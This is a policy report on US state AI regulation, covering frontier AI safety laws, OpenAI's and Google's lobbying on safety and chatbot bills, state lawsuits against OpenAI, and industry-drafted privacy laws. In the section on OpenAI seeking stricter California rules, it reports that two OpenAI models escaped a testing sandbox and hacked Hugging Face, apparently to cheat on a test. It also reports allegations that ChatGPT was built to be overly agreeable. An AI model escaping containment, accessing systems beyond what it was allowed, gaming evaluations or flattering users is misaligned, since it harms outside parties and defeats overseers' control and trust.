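All three laws use SB 3444's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and count any later fine-tuning toward it. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a summary of each new model's risk assessments when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

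A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 3444 did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
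| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can seek the fines above | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| What equivalent federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |

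In all three states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some summaries of these laws contain mistakes. For example, CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the act sets it at 72 hours.

It is harder to say which companies the laws cover, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which listed only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since Wired reported that SB 3444 would probably also cover Google, Anthropic and Meta.

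The Illinois act, in the last row of the table, is the closest OpenAI came to getting what it asked for in 2025. A developer can satisfy the whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and outside audits. Signing an agreement with a federal agency would not be enough. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act.

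### Lawsuits and published safety plans

None of the three laws takes away an injured person's right to sue. Each says that its duties add to those in other laws and that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law." In the chlorine example, all 150 victims could therefore sue for negligence, and the developer would owe $300 million instead of $180 million under SB 3444. If the company had promised in its framework to run the missing test, Illinois could also fine it up to $1 million for not doing so. Most of the financial pressure on a careless developer would still come from tort law.

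The laws don't create new claims for victims. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act both state that they create no private right of action. California's law has no such sentence, but only the attorney general can seek its fines. It does let employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger.

Under SB 1047, the quality of a developer's safety plan and how faithfully the developer had followed it would have been "relevant but not conclusive" when a court decided whether the developer took reasonable care. The enacted laws don't specify whether a plan can count for or against a developer, so judges would presumably apply the ordinary rules of evidence.

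A plan could help either side. If a company promised a test and skipped it, the victims could use the plan to show that the company knew about the precaution and thought it worth taking. If the company did everything in its plan, it could offer the plan as evidence of care. That evidence should not end the case, because all three laws say they don't relieve anyone of duties under other law. A jury could still decide the plan itself was careless. Victims in California and New York could also point to the legislatures' findings, which say that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care." Findings don't create a legal duty, but they would make it harder to argue that lawmakers thought publishing a plan was enough.

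This gives companies a reason to write vague plans. A company that breaks a specific promise can be fined, and the promise can be used as evidence against it at trial, while a general statement of principles carries little risk. New York's wording may help a little because it requires a description "in detail" of how the company handles each risk, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" the risks.

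The Illinois audit could matter more in court than the plan. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, which include following the plan, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that read about a serious gap in its testing and carried on would struggle to claim later that nobody knew. Such evidence could turn a negligence case into a recklessness case and make punitive damages more likely.

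Two other differences from SB 1047 favor developers. None of the enacted laws voids contract terms that pass liability to customers. New York's law also states that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, although a developer could probably have argued that anyway.

### Lehane's case for "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls the strategy behind OpenAI's endorsements "reverse federalism." In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026), he said the aim was to get big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress. He cited the technology industry's success with state privacy laws as the model.

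OpenAI would have preferred a federal law. Lehane told Politico that it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and get one, but that California, New York and Illinois were not going to wait. Lehane thought these states were certain to regulate AI, and the open question was how. Lehane also said that governors mattered most, because they worried about losing the economic benefits of AI.

OpenAI's campaign fits two of the six explanations for going to the states. OpenAI asked for federal rules first and turned to the states after Congress failed to act, as we'd expect if the states were its second choice. It also supported mild laws where it expected regulation anyway, as a company would if it were trying to prevent harsher ones. The campaign fits less well with the idea that companies go to the states because states make tort law, since OpenAI was promoting laws on safety reports and audits,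 and these laws left tort law unchanged. It also wasn't looking for legislatures with few staff.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, listed three elements that every state should adopt: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Lehane credited California, New York and Illinois with agreeing on these, although only Illinois requires an audit. He also warned of "policy creep" if states added much more, and said that they should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. So OpenAI wanted the shared standard to serve partly as an upper limit on state rules, even though no state can stop another from going further.

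Lawyers disagree about whether the strategy has produced a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard." But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the same law an addition to an "emerging patchwork." The first description seems closer for the largest developers, because a company that writes one framework, hires one auditor and reports every incident within 72 hours will meet most of what all three states require. The laws don't standardize liability, however, so a company that satisfies all three still faces 50 different sets of tort rules.

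So far the strategy has worked only in states run by Democrats. Politico pointed out that OpenAI will need Republican legislators too, and Lehane suggested that laws in Republican-run states might emphasize children's safety more. The company has since hired a former aide to Georgia's Republican House speaker to lead its state policy work in the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

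### Did OpenAI weaken the bills?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. He also said the company had watered down the RAISE Act, mainly by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, makes a similar charge. Calvin has a stake in the dispute, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on it.

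The bills became weaker before they passed into law. According to the California Assembly committee, amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS reports that legislators added an outside audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped its outside audit requirement. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors.

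It is much harder to show that OpenAI caused any particular cut. Other companies lobbied on the same bills, and Newsom had already vetoed a stricter one. A spokesperson for Newsom told Politico that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI. Lobbyists also have an interest in exaggerating their influence, so Lehane's account deserves some of the same caution as Calvin's. The best evidence for the charge is in New York, where the final act was close to the California text, as OpenAI wanted. But bringing the act closer to that text also lowered the number of victims that counts as a catastrophe, which made the act stricter.

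Illinois fits Calvin's account less well, as Calvin acknowledged. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a bill that copied the California and New York laws and didn't require audits, and was "pleasantly surprised" when the company endorsed one that did. Calvin thought OpenAI might have reconsidered its approach after its earlier efforts went badly. But at the time, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending heavily against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress.

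### When copying raises the standard

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that all of them called for companies to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. The strictest bills had failed, while the ones that became law mostly required what leading companies already did. No later bill in the comparison revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

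CSIS does not credit any one company with this agreement. It found that many of the same experts, advocacy groups and companies had worked on several of these measures at once, and that state legislators had coordinated with each other. Newsom had also invited other states to copy California. Some of the matching that Lehane describes as OpenAI's strategy might therefore have happened without OpenAI.

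Anthropic also had a part in it. It wrote its proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, for legislators to use and published it while the main state bills were under debate. CSIS counts the framework among the lightest of the nine measures and was surprised that it had no security requirements. In Illinois, though, Anthropic backed a much more demanding bill, SB 3261, which became SB 315, before OpenAI supported the legislation. SB 3261 is probably the "competing bill" that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* said Anthropic supported. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called the resulting law "relatively strong."

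SB 315 is the best evidence that standards can rise as states copy each other's laws. Illinois took the stricter version of most provisions on which California and New York differed, such as the reporting deadline and whistleblower protection, and added the audit requirement. Lehane then began listing audits among the essentials for every state. A fourth state that copies Illinois would start from a higher standard than New York did a year earlier.

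The audit is still weaker than the one in SB 1047. Auditors under that bill would have checked whether a developer had met a legal duty of reasonable care. In Illinois they check whether it has met the act's requirements, mainly by following its own plan. An auditor should notice if the chlorine developer never ran a test of the dosing system that its plan promised, but the company could pass without the test if the plan never mentioned one.

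The auditor's independence is also limited. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write rules for auditors and would have let the attorney general seek penalties against dishonest ones. The Illinois act has no penalties for auditors.

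The audits also don't begin until 2028. If Congress overrides state AI laws before then, companies may never have to undergo one. OpenAI could have endorsed the requirement without expecting to be bound by it for long. That may be too cynical, since OpenAI also wants audits in a federal law, but the endorsement would be stronger evidence of its willingness to be audited if the requirement had taken effect immediately.

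### OpenAI asks California for stricter rules

On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to improve their security throughout development.

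The request came after two of OpenAI's models escaped a secure testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report this. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no indication that the break-in hurt anyone. OpenAI might have had to report it under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The proposal was therefore aimed at a gap in the law that OpenAI's own models had exposed.

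Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could also create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so most startups would avoid these costs unless California lowered that threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and that a rule can make AI safer while helping the company that proposed it.

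A week later, OpenAI endorsed another California bill. In an August 28 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company said it "strongly supports" new safeguards for children who use companion chatbots.

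## Google and the state bills on chatbot safety

California already had a companion chatbot law, SB 243, when OpenAI endorsed SB 1119. Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, while grieving parents in several states were suing AI companies. The law requires companies to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot, MLex reported. It covers AI companions, which Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes as systems that simulate a continuous human-like relationship by asking for personal details and remembering them.

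SB 243 also lets people sue. So do Oregon's SB 1546 and a Washington bill, which both passed in March 2026, according to Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that works on chatbot bills in several states.

In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho took up bills that closely resembled Oregon's. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the texts in March and found three recurring differences from Oregon's, all favorable to companies. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

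### What the changes would do to a family's lawsuit

Suppose a 15-year-old is hospitalized after spending weeks discussing self-harm with a chatbot that never mentions a crisis line. The family wants to sue the company that runs the chatbot.

The family's first problem could be where the chatbot appeared. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as introduced, did not apply to a chatbot that "is a feature within another software application." All the other bills except Georgia's had a similar exemption. If the teenager used a chatbot inside a social media app, the bill would not have required the company to refer users to a crisis line, so neither the family nor the state could accuse it of violating the act. The family could still sue for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that a careful company would have referred the teenager to a crisis line, rather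 than point to a statute that required it.

Even if the act applied, the family might be unable to sue under it. In the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, civil penalties "are to be sought by the attorney general," and nothing in the act creates a private right of action. The family can complain to the attorney general but can't force a lawsuit. If the attorney general does sue, the company owes at most $1,000 per violation and $500,000 in total, unless the actual damages are higher.

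The extra protections for minors also depend on what the company knows. In Idaho they apply only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" about the user's age, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose*. Colorado's bill used nearly the same phrase, and Arizona's protected only "an account holder who is a minor." A company could therefore argue that it owed a teenager no extra protection because the teenager had lied about their age or never opened an account.

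The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, warned Hawaii legislators that a company could ignore obvious signs of a user's age and then plausibly claim it wasn't certain. The group wanted the law to cover users who a company "should reasonably know" are minors, which is close to the standard a jury would apply in a negligence case.

The chatbot bills created no new grounds for lawsuits but left existing ones in place, so they did not give companies the immunity that SB 3444 offered in Illinois. Transformer's description of the bills as shielding companies from liability slightly overstates their effect.

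The Colorado and Hawaii bills also protected companies that supply a model for someone else's chatbot. If a startup built a companion app on Google's Gemini model, the startup would have to comply with the act, and Google would not be liable for the startup's violations. Google had been in a similar position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where it was sued as the alleged maker of a component. Aidgentic, a small company that builds AI tools for other businesses, opposed the Hawaii bill because of this protection, arguing that small operators can't fix safety flaws in models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google control.

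### Did one author write the six bills?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found that the year's chatbot bills, from 34 states, varied widely even in how they defined a chatbot. This makes the similarity among these six bills harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the language in these bills matches nearly word for word. Colorado's bill exempted six kinds of system, from tools for developers and researchers to those that a business uses only internally. The Hawaii draft before the House in March listed the same six in the same order. The shared language is older than Oregon's law. Senator Eliot Bostar introduced the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) on January 21, weeks before Oregon's bill passed. The legislators may have worked from an early draft of the Oregon bill, or from a model bill that someone gave to all of them.

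Similar wording doesn't show who wrote the chatbot bills, because legislators can copy from other states without a company's help. Illinois, for example, borrowed long passages from California and New York for its frontier AI law. Transformer concluded that the chatbot bills "were coordinated in some form," which is a reasonable inference, but neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about Google's part in writing them.

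Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments" and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support. Connolly was describing a general practice and cited no document about these bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but told Transformer that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Consistent requests in several states could produce similar bills even if nobody circulated a complete draft.

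Tim Hruza testified on Google's behalf in support of a chatbot safety bill in Nebraska on February 9, and the Nebraska Legislature (2026) recorded no opponents at the hearing.

### Google's requests in Hawaii

Hawaii has the best public record of the changes Google wanted. The state's bill, SB 3001, originated locally. Senator Jarrett Keohokalole held a hearing in January about a 12-year-old girl's use of a chatbot and planned legislation based partly on another lawmaker's bill, according to Civil Beat's *State lawmakers want to protect Hawaiʻi kids from AI chatbots* (2026).

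Nahelani Parsons submitted a written statement on behalf of Google for the bill's first hearing, on February 10. It appears after the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' testimony (2026) in the collected statements. Parsons supported the bill but asked for a page and a half of amendments. Google objected to the bill's express coverage of chatbots "integrated into" other platforms and of people who used a chatbot as guests, so it is unlikely to have written those parts of the original bill.

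The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which the governor signed in July, granted some of the requests and refused others:

| Google's request in February | The act as signed |
|---|---|
| Delete a clause that Google read as a private right of action | Creates no private right of action |
| Cover only people with an account or profile | Covers only people with an account or profile |
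| Leave out chatbots built into other services | Covers only AI companions, including built-in ones |
| Remind minors every three hours, not every hour | Every hour, unless a disclaimer is always visible |
| Allow a year to prepare | In force on signing |

The act's wording on private lawsuits is unusually broad. It creates no right to sue and says that nothing in it should "support a private right of action under any other law." A family's lawyer would normally want to tell the jury that the company broke a safety statute, but in Hawaii the company could argue that this phrase forbids the lawyer from doing so. The family would cite another clause, which preserves companies' duties under other laws, and a court would have to decide.

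Google was more direct about lawsuits in written testimony than at a hearing. At a House hearing on March 18, Representative Ikaika Hussey asked Parsons whether Google or the technology industry would object to a private right of action. Parsons promised to check and assumed that it "might bring in some challenges," according to the transcript in Civil Beat's *House Standing Committee on Economic Development & Technology* (2026). In written testimony five weeks earlier, Parsons had asked the Senate to delete a clause, and the only reason given was that it created a private right of action.

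The exemption for built-in chatbots caused confusion at the same hearing. The committee's chair, Greggor Ilagan, believed the bill covered ChatGPT and Gemini. Jaisimha replied that Meta AI would be exempt because it is built into Facebook, and that Gemini might be too because Google had integrated it with its other products. Ilagan had already asked Radji Tolentino, an enforcement attorney at the state's consumer protection office, who did not know. Google's examples in February had been modest: suggestions in Google Maps and document summaries in Google Docs. Few people would want a suicide protocol for Google Maps, but the wording could have exempted much more.

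The final act solved this problem by including no exemption for built-in chatbots, but its definition of an AI companion created another. A system now counts only if it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product doesn't meet the second condition because it answers questions about feelings but doesn't raise the subject.

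Google was not responsible for every cut. The original bill barred chatbots from making statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence" or romance. The state attorney general's office recommended deleting these limits because they might violate the First Amendment, and they were gone by March. The Young People's Alliance considered their absence a central flaw in the bill. Google had listed the limits on romantic personas among its reasons for supporting the bill.

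### Privacy, uniformity and cost

Google told Hawaii that hourly reminders would add to an "unworkable patchwork," because California and New York required them every three hours. The point about reminders is fair, since a company gains nothing by building a separate timer for each state. In March, Parsons again said that Google's amendments would bring Hawaii into line with other states, naming California, Oregon and Washington. But according to Jaisimha, all three allow private lawsuits. A company that wanted uniform rules above all would have asked Hawaii to allow them too. Jaisimha also said that technology companies had stayed neutral on private lawsuits in all three states, which suggests that they can accept them.

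Businesses have long argued that private rights of action encourage frivolous lawsuits. Jaisimha, a former product manager at Microsoft and Amazon, answered that Washington and Oregon require an "injury in fact," so someone who merely noticed a missing disclaimer could not sue. Jaisimha also told the committee that lawyers at those companies had reviewed new features for possible liability before release, and that their advice changed what the companies did.

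Bagchi made the industry's privacy argument to Transformer, saying there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive." If a company is liable whenever it should have known a user's age, it may demand identification from everyone, including adults. Hawaii's legislature wrote into the act that it wanted to avoid mandatory collection of identity documents. Colorado's final law, however, requires companies to estimate users' ages, according to the Kiowa County Press. Estimating an age doesn't require an identity document, though it probably does require analyzing what people type. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to be careful in choosing how companies check ages, but a weaker reason to let them avoid checking.

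Other trade groups worried about scope and cost. CTIA, which represents wireless carriers, wanted a clear exemption for customer service bots. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected to limits on targeted advertising that the Senate had added to the Hawaii bill, and predicted that small companies would lose the revenue that pays for free services. It also thought that public reports on safety systems would help people evade those systems. In Nebraska, *Support Nebraska Business with LB 1185* (2026), a guest editorial in Silicon Prairie News, argued for regulation on business grounds, saying that companies need certainty and that "nonburdensome" rules would provide it.

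### Which bills became law

By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They included four of the six states in Transformer's comparison, and Hawaii followed in July.

| Bill | Google's support, as reported in March | Exemption for built-in chatbots in March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho S 1297 | Not reported | Yes | Law in March 2026, in force July 2027 |
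| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Yes | Law in April 2026, as part of LB 525 |
| Georgia SB 540 | Not reported | No | Passed by June 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Not reported | Yes | Signed in May 2026, in force January 2027 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Yes | Signed in July 2026, in force at once |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Yes | Passed the House, not law as of June 2026 |

Nebraska's bill seemed to have failed in March because it hadn't advanced for a month. Legislators then added parts of it to LB 525, a farm data privacy bill, which passed with 49 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 525* (2026).

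People who had worked on Colorado's law disagreed about its strength. Healthier Colorado, an advocacy group, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country in its announcement, *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026). Murray reported in the Denver Post that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final version did not go far enough (*New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*). Two lawyers considered the exemptions important enough to mention in the title of their analysis, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026).

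These laws cover more kinds of chatbots than California's. Eichen and Leong found that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not its maker designed it as a companion. A teenager who confides in a homework chatbot may therefore have more formal protection in Idaho than in California, but Idaho, unlike California, doesn't give families a right to sue.

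### The consumer groups' model bill

In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published their own model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). The bill reused language from existing laws and bills where possible, and was meant to withstand constitutional challenges because industry groups had sued over earlier technology laws.

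The consumer groups' bill would let people sue companies that break its rules on privacy, data security and disclosure, according to the summary in Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026). Regulators could also enforce it, and companies would have to publish figures on user safety. Both sides wanted a text that many states could adopt, but the consumer groups put their names on theirs.

*Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported that in April a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen listed 25 states that were considering laws to expose AI companies to civil suits over harm from chatbots, and three that had enacted protections. The three are probably California, Oregon and Washington.

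Hawaii's legislature considered both approaches. A House bill, HB 1782, included a private right of action, and the Young People's Alliance urged legislators to copy that provision into SB 3001, but they did not. Google's support for SB 3001 fits the idea that companies back a mild law to prevent a stricter one, because a stricter bill was under consideration in the same session and the version Google wanted left out private lawsuits. It fits less well with the idea that companies go to the states because busy legislators will accept ready-made text, since Hawaii rewrote the bill's scope and rejected several of Google's requests.

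### Eight attorneys general sue OpenAI

Critics of the six bills also doubted that attorneys general could enforce them. In its *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General warned that SB 3001 would require more money and staff. The state's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator, because its lawyers lacked the technical knowledge to write well-targeted subpoenas. Ilagan saw the need but declined to put the money in the bill, and the signed act provides none. Idaho's statement of purpose forecast no additional spending.

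On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for younger users.

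The states want damages, civil penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless they can be shown to be aligned with human values. These demands go far beyond compensation for one injured child, so attorneys general do not seem too timid or too busy to take on a large AI company.

But the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that the suits rest on general consumer protection laws, so the suits are poor evidence that the new chatbot laws will work. Five of the eight states were not on Eichen and Leong's June list of states with chatbot laws, and Idaho's law does not take effect until July 2027.

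The older laws can also be much more expensive to break. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection laws. That is 750 times the $500,000 cap in Idaho's act. Hawaii's legislature cited the verdict in its chatbot act. Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

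Whether a family benefits from this kind of enforcement depends on where they live. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but only eight, seven of them Republicans, joined this effort (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued separately in June, and private plaintiffs had filed dozens of their own suits against OpenAI.

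## Data privacy laws that bar private lawsuits

Lehane's model for reverse federalism is a group of state laws on personal data. They usually let people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, correct or delete it, and opt out of its sale or its use in targeted advertising. If the company ignores a request, the person who made it generally can't sue under these laws. Twenty-four states have passed such a law since 2018, and most follow the text of a bill that failed in Washington State.

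### Washington's dispute over private lawsuits

California passed the first of these laws in 2018, over Amazon's opposition. In January 2019 Reuven Carlyle, a state senator in Washington, introduced the Washington Privacy Act, which borrowed from the European Union's data protection law and left enforcement to the state attorney general. The Senate passed it 46–1, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. The bill failed in the House, where members wanted companies to ask permission before collecting data and consumers to be able to sue. Both chambers passed a second bill in 2020, but negotiators could not agree on who should enforce it.

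Microsoft, which is based near Seattle, led the lobbying for the Washington Privacy Act. Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) says that the company still wanted a federal law, but that efforts to pass one had stalled and the states were leading. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026), in *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the political reform group Issue One, write that Microsoft's president phoned legislators and a policy director crossed out unwanted sections of the final draft. The attorney general's office testified in favor of allowing private lawsuits, but legislators left them out of the bill. In February 2020, a lawyer from that office told a House committee that the office was "unable to effectively enforce this bill as currently written," according to the advocacy blog The Nexus.

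The third attempt, in 2021, shows more clearly what the companies cared about. In March Samantha Kersul, a lobbyist for TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged legislators to pass the bill and called it the best-negotiated privacy bill in the country. Drew Hansen, a House committee chair, then added a limited private right of action. In April Kersul opposed the bill, warning that it would mean "opening the floodgates for class-action liabilities," as Sanders reported in *Industry-backed digital privacy bill sees head-spinning changes*. Yet Hansen's version let people sue only to stop future violations, not for money. Hansen made other changes too, but Kersul cited private lawsuits as her reason for opposing the bill.

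Washington State still has no comprehensive privacy law. Representative Shelley Kloba has introduced a bill with a private right of action every year since 2021, and none has reached the House floor. The legislature allowed private lawsuits in its 2026 chatbot bill, so it doesn't oppose them in general. Kloba may now propose a compromise in which people could sue over some violations and the attorney general would seek civil penalties for the rest.

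### Amazon's draft in Virginia

Virginia passed a data privacy law in a few weeks, after Washington had failed for years to pass one. The sponsor, Senator David Marsden, confirmed to reporters that Amazon had drafted the bill, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021). Amazon lobbyist Meade Spotts gave him the text. Marsden had earlier sponsored an Amazon-written bill on delivery robots, and he said the company was "surprised how easy that went."

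Amazon's draft closely followed the Washington bill. The draft barred consumers from suing, let companies track people's internet searches to build marketing profiles, and included exemptions for recordings from smart speakers. Microsoft and Amazon testified for the bill, the digital rights group EFF noted while it was pending. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia attorney who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said consumer advocates learned of the bill only shortly before it passed.

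Marsden called the law a compromise and pointed out that Virginians had no such rights before. He also told The Markup, a nonprofit news site, that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." That fits the idea that companies succeed where legislators have little help drafting bills. But Amazon had other advantages in Virginia. It had chosen the state for its second headquarters, and its political donations there rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.

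Reuters also obtained hundreds of internal Amazon documents, which are better evidence of motive than public testimony. In one, written in 2018 while California was considering its privacy bill, Amazon said it strongly preferred "no regulation" but would seek amendments to narrow any new requirements "if regulation becomes inevitable." A former employee said the company later shifted effort from defeating bills to drafting favorable ones for friendly legislatures. Amazon therefore seems to have backed a mild law because it expected a harsher one. No comparable internal document about OpenAI's or Google's work on state AI bills has become public.

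Amazon replied that some of the documents were early drafts or out of date. It said it supported the Virginia bill because the bill gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers, and that it opposed private lawsuits because state officials should handle complaints. It also said it preferred a national law, but did not name a federal bill it had supported.

### What the lobbying records prove

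In April 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (Feathers, 2021) identified 14 states with bills based on the Virginia framework or a weaker one. A year later, The Markup's *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reviewed records from 31 states and found that technology companies had supplied draft language in Minnesota, Utah, Virginia and Washington.

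Utah's privacy bill began when a lawyer for technology companies in California called State Senator Kirk Cullimore, told him that clients were struggling with California's new law, and sent suggested wording for a simpler one. Cullimore introduced the bill. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, later helped write a substitute version, which the governor signed in March 2022. The coalition also asked Hawaii legislators to stop a bill it considered too different from Virginia's law, and another trade group urged Minnesota to "mirror" the Virginia law. In 2026, Lehane also used the word "mirror" to describe what OpenAI wanted from large states.

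The evidence that companies wrote the text is strongest in Virginia, where the bill's sponsor admits it, but it is also strong for a 2017 Washington law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and voice recordings. Emails that Reuters obtained show that companies persuaded legislators to insert alternative language, often word for word. Amazon's staff concluded that the law would have "little, if any" direct impact on the company's practices.

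The Markup's best-known figure is Feathers and Ng's count of 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented five large companies and two trade groups while the 31 legislatures considered privacy bills. This count is weaker evidence because many states don't make lobbyists disclose which bills they work on, so some of the 445 may have worked on other issues, such as taxes or warehouses. Feathers and Ng acknowledge that nobody can measure how much the lobbying changed the laws.

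They also describe how the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group partly funded by Amazon and other technology companies, advised Marsden as a neutral expert. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Register (2022) that it was inaccurate to imply that the group's Stacey Gray directly represented large technology companies. Kaminski also saw strengths in Colorado's law, which The Markup had included in its account of industry influence. The law bans manipulative consent screens and lets the attorney general write further rules. Lobbyists therefore did not always get the weakest version of a law, even where there were many of them.

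Alaska has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, although Zeng and colleagues say that lobbyists overwhelmed its small, part-time legislature. This counts against the idea that companies get the laws they want wherever legislators have few staff. A small staff may make it easier for lobbyists to block a bill as well as to get one passed.

### Twenty-four laws and one limited right to sue

Nineteen states passed comprehensive privacy laws between June 2018 and June 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). After a pause in 2025, Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont did so in 2026. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states because it includes Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The International Association of Privacy Professionals excludes Florida and counts 23,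 according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*.

Only California's law lets individuals sue, and only over data security, according to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Californians may have a claim if hackers steal their records because a company protected them carelessly, but only the state can act if a company ignores a request to delete the records.

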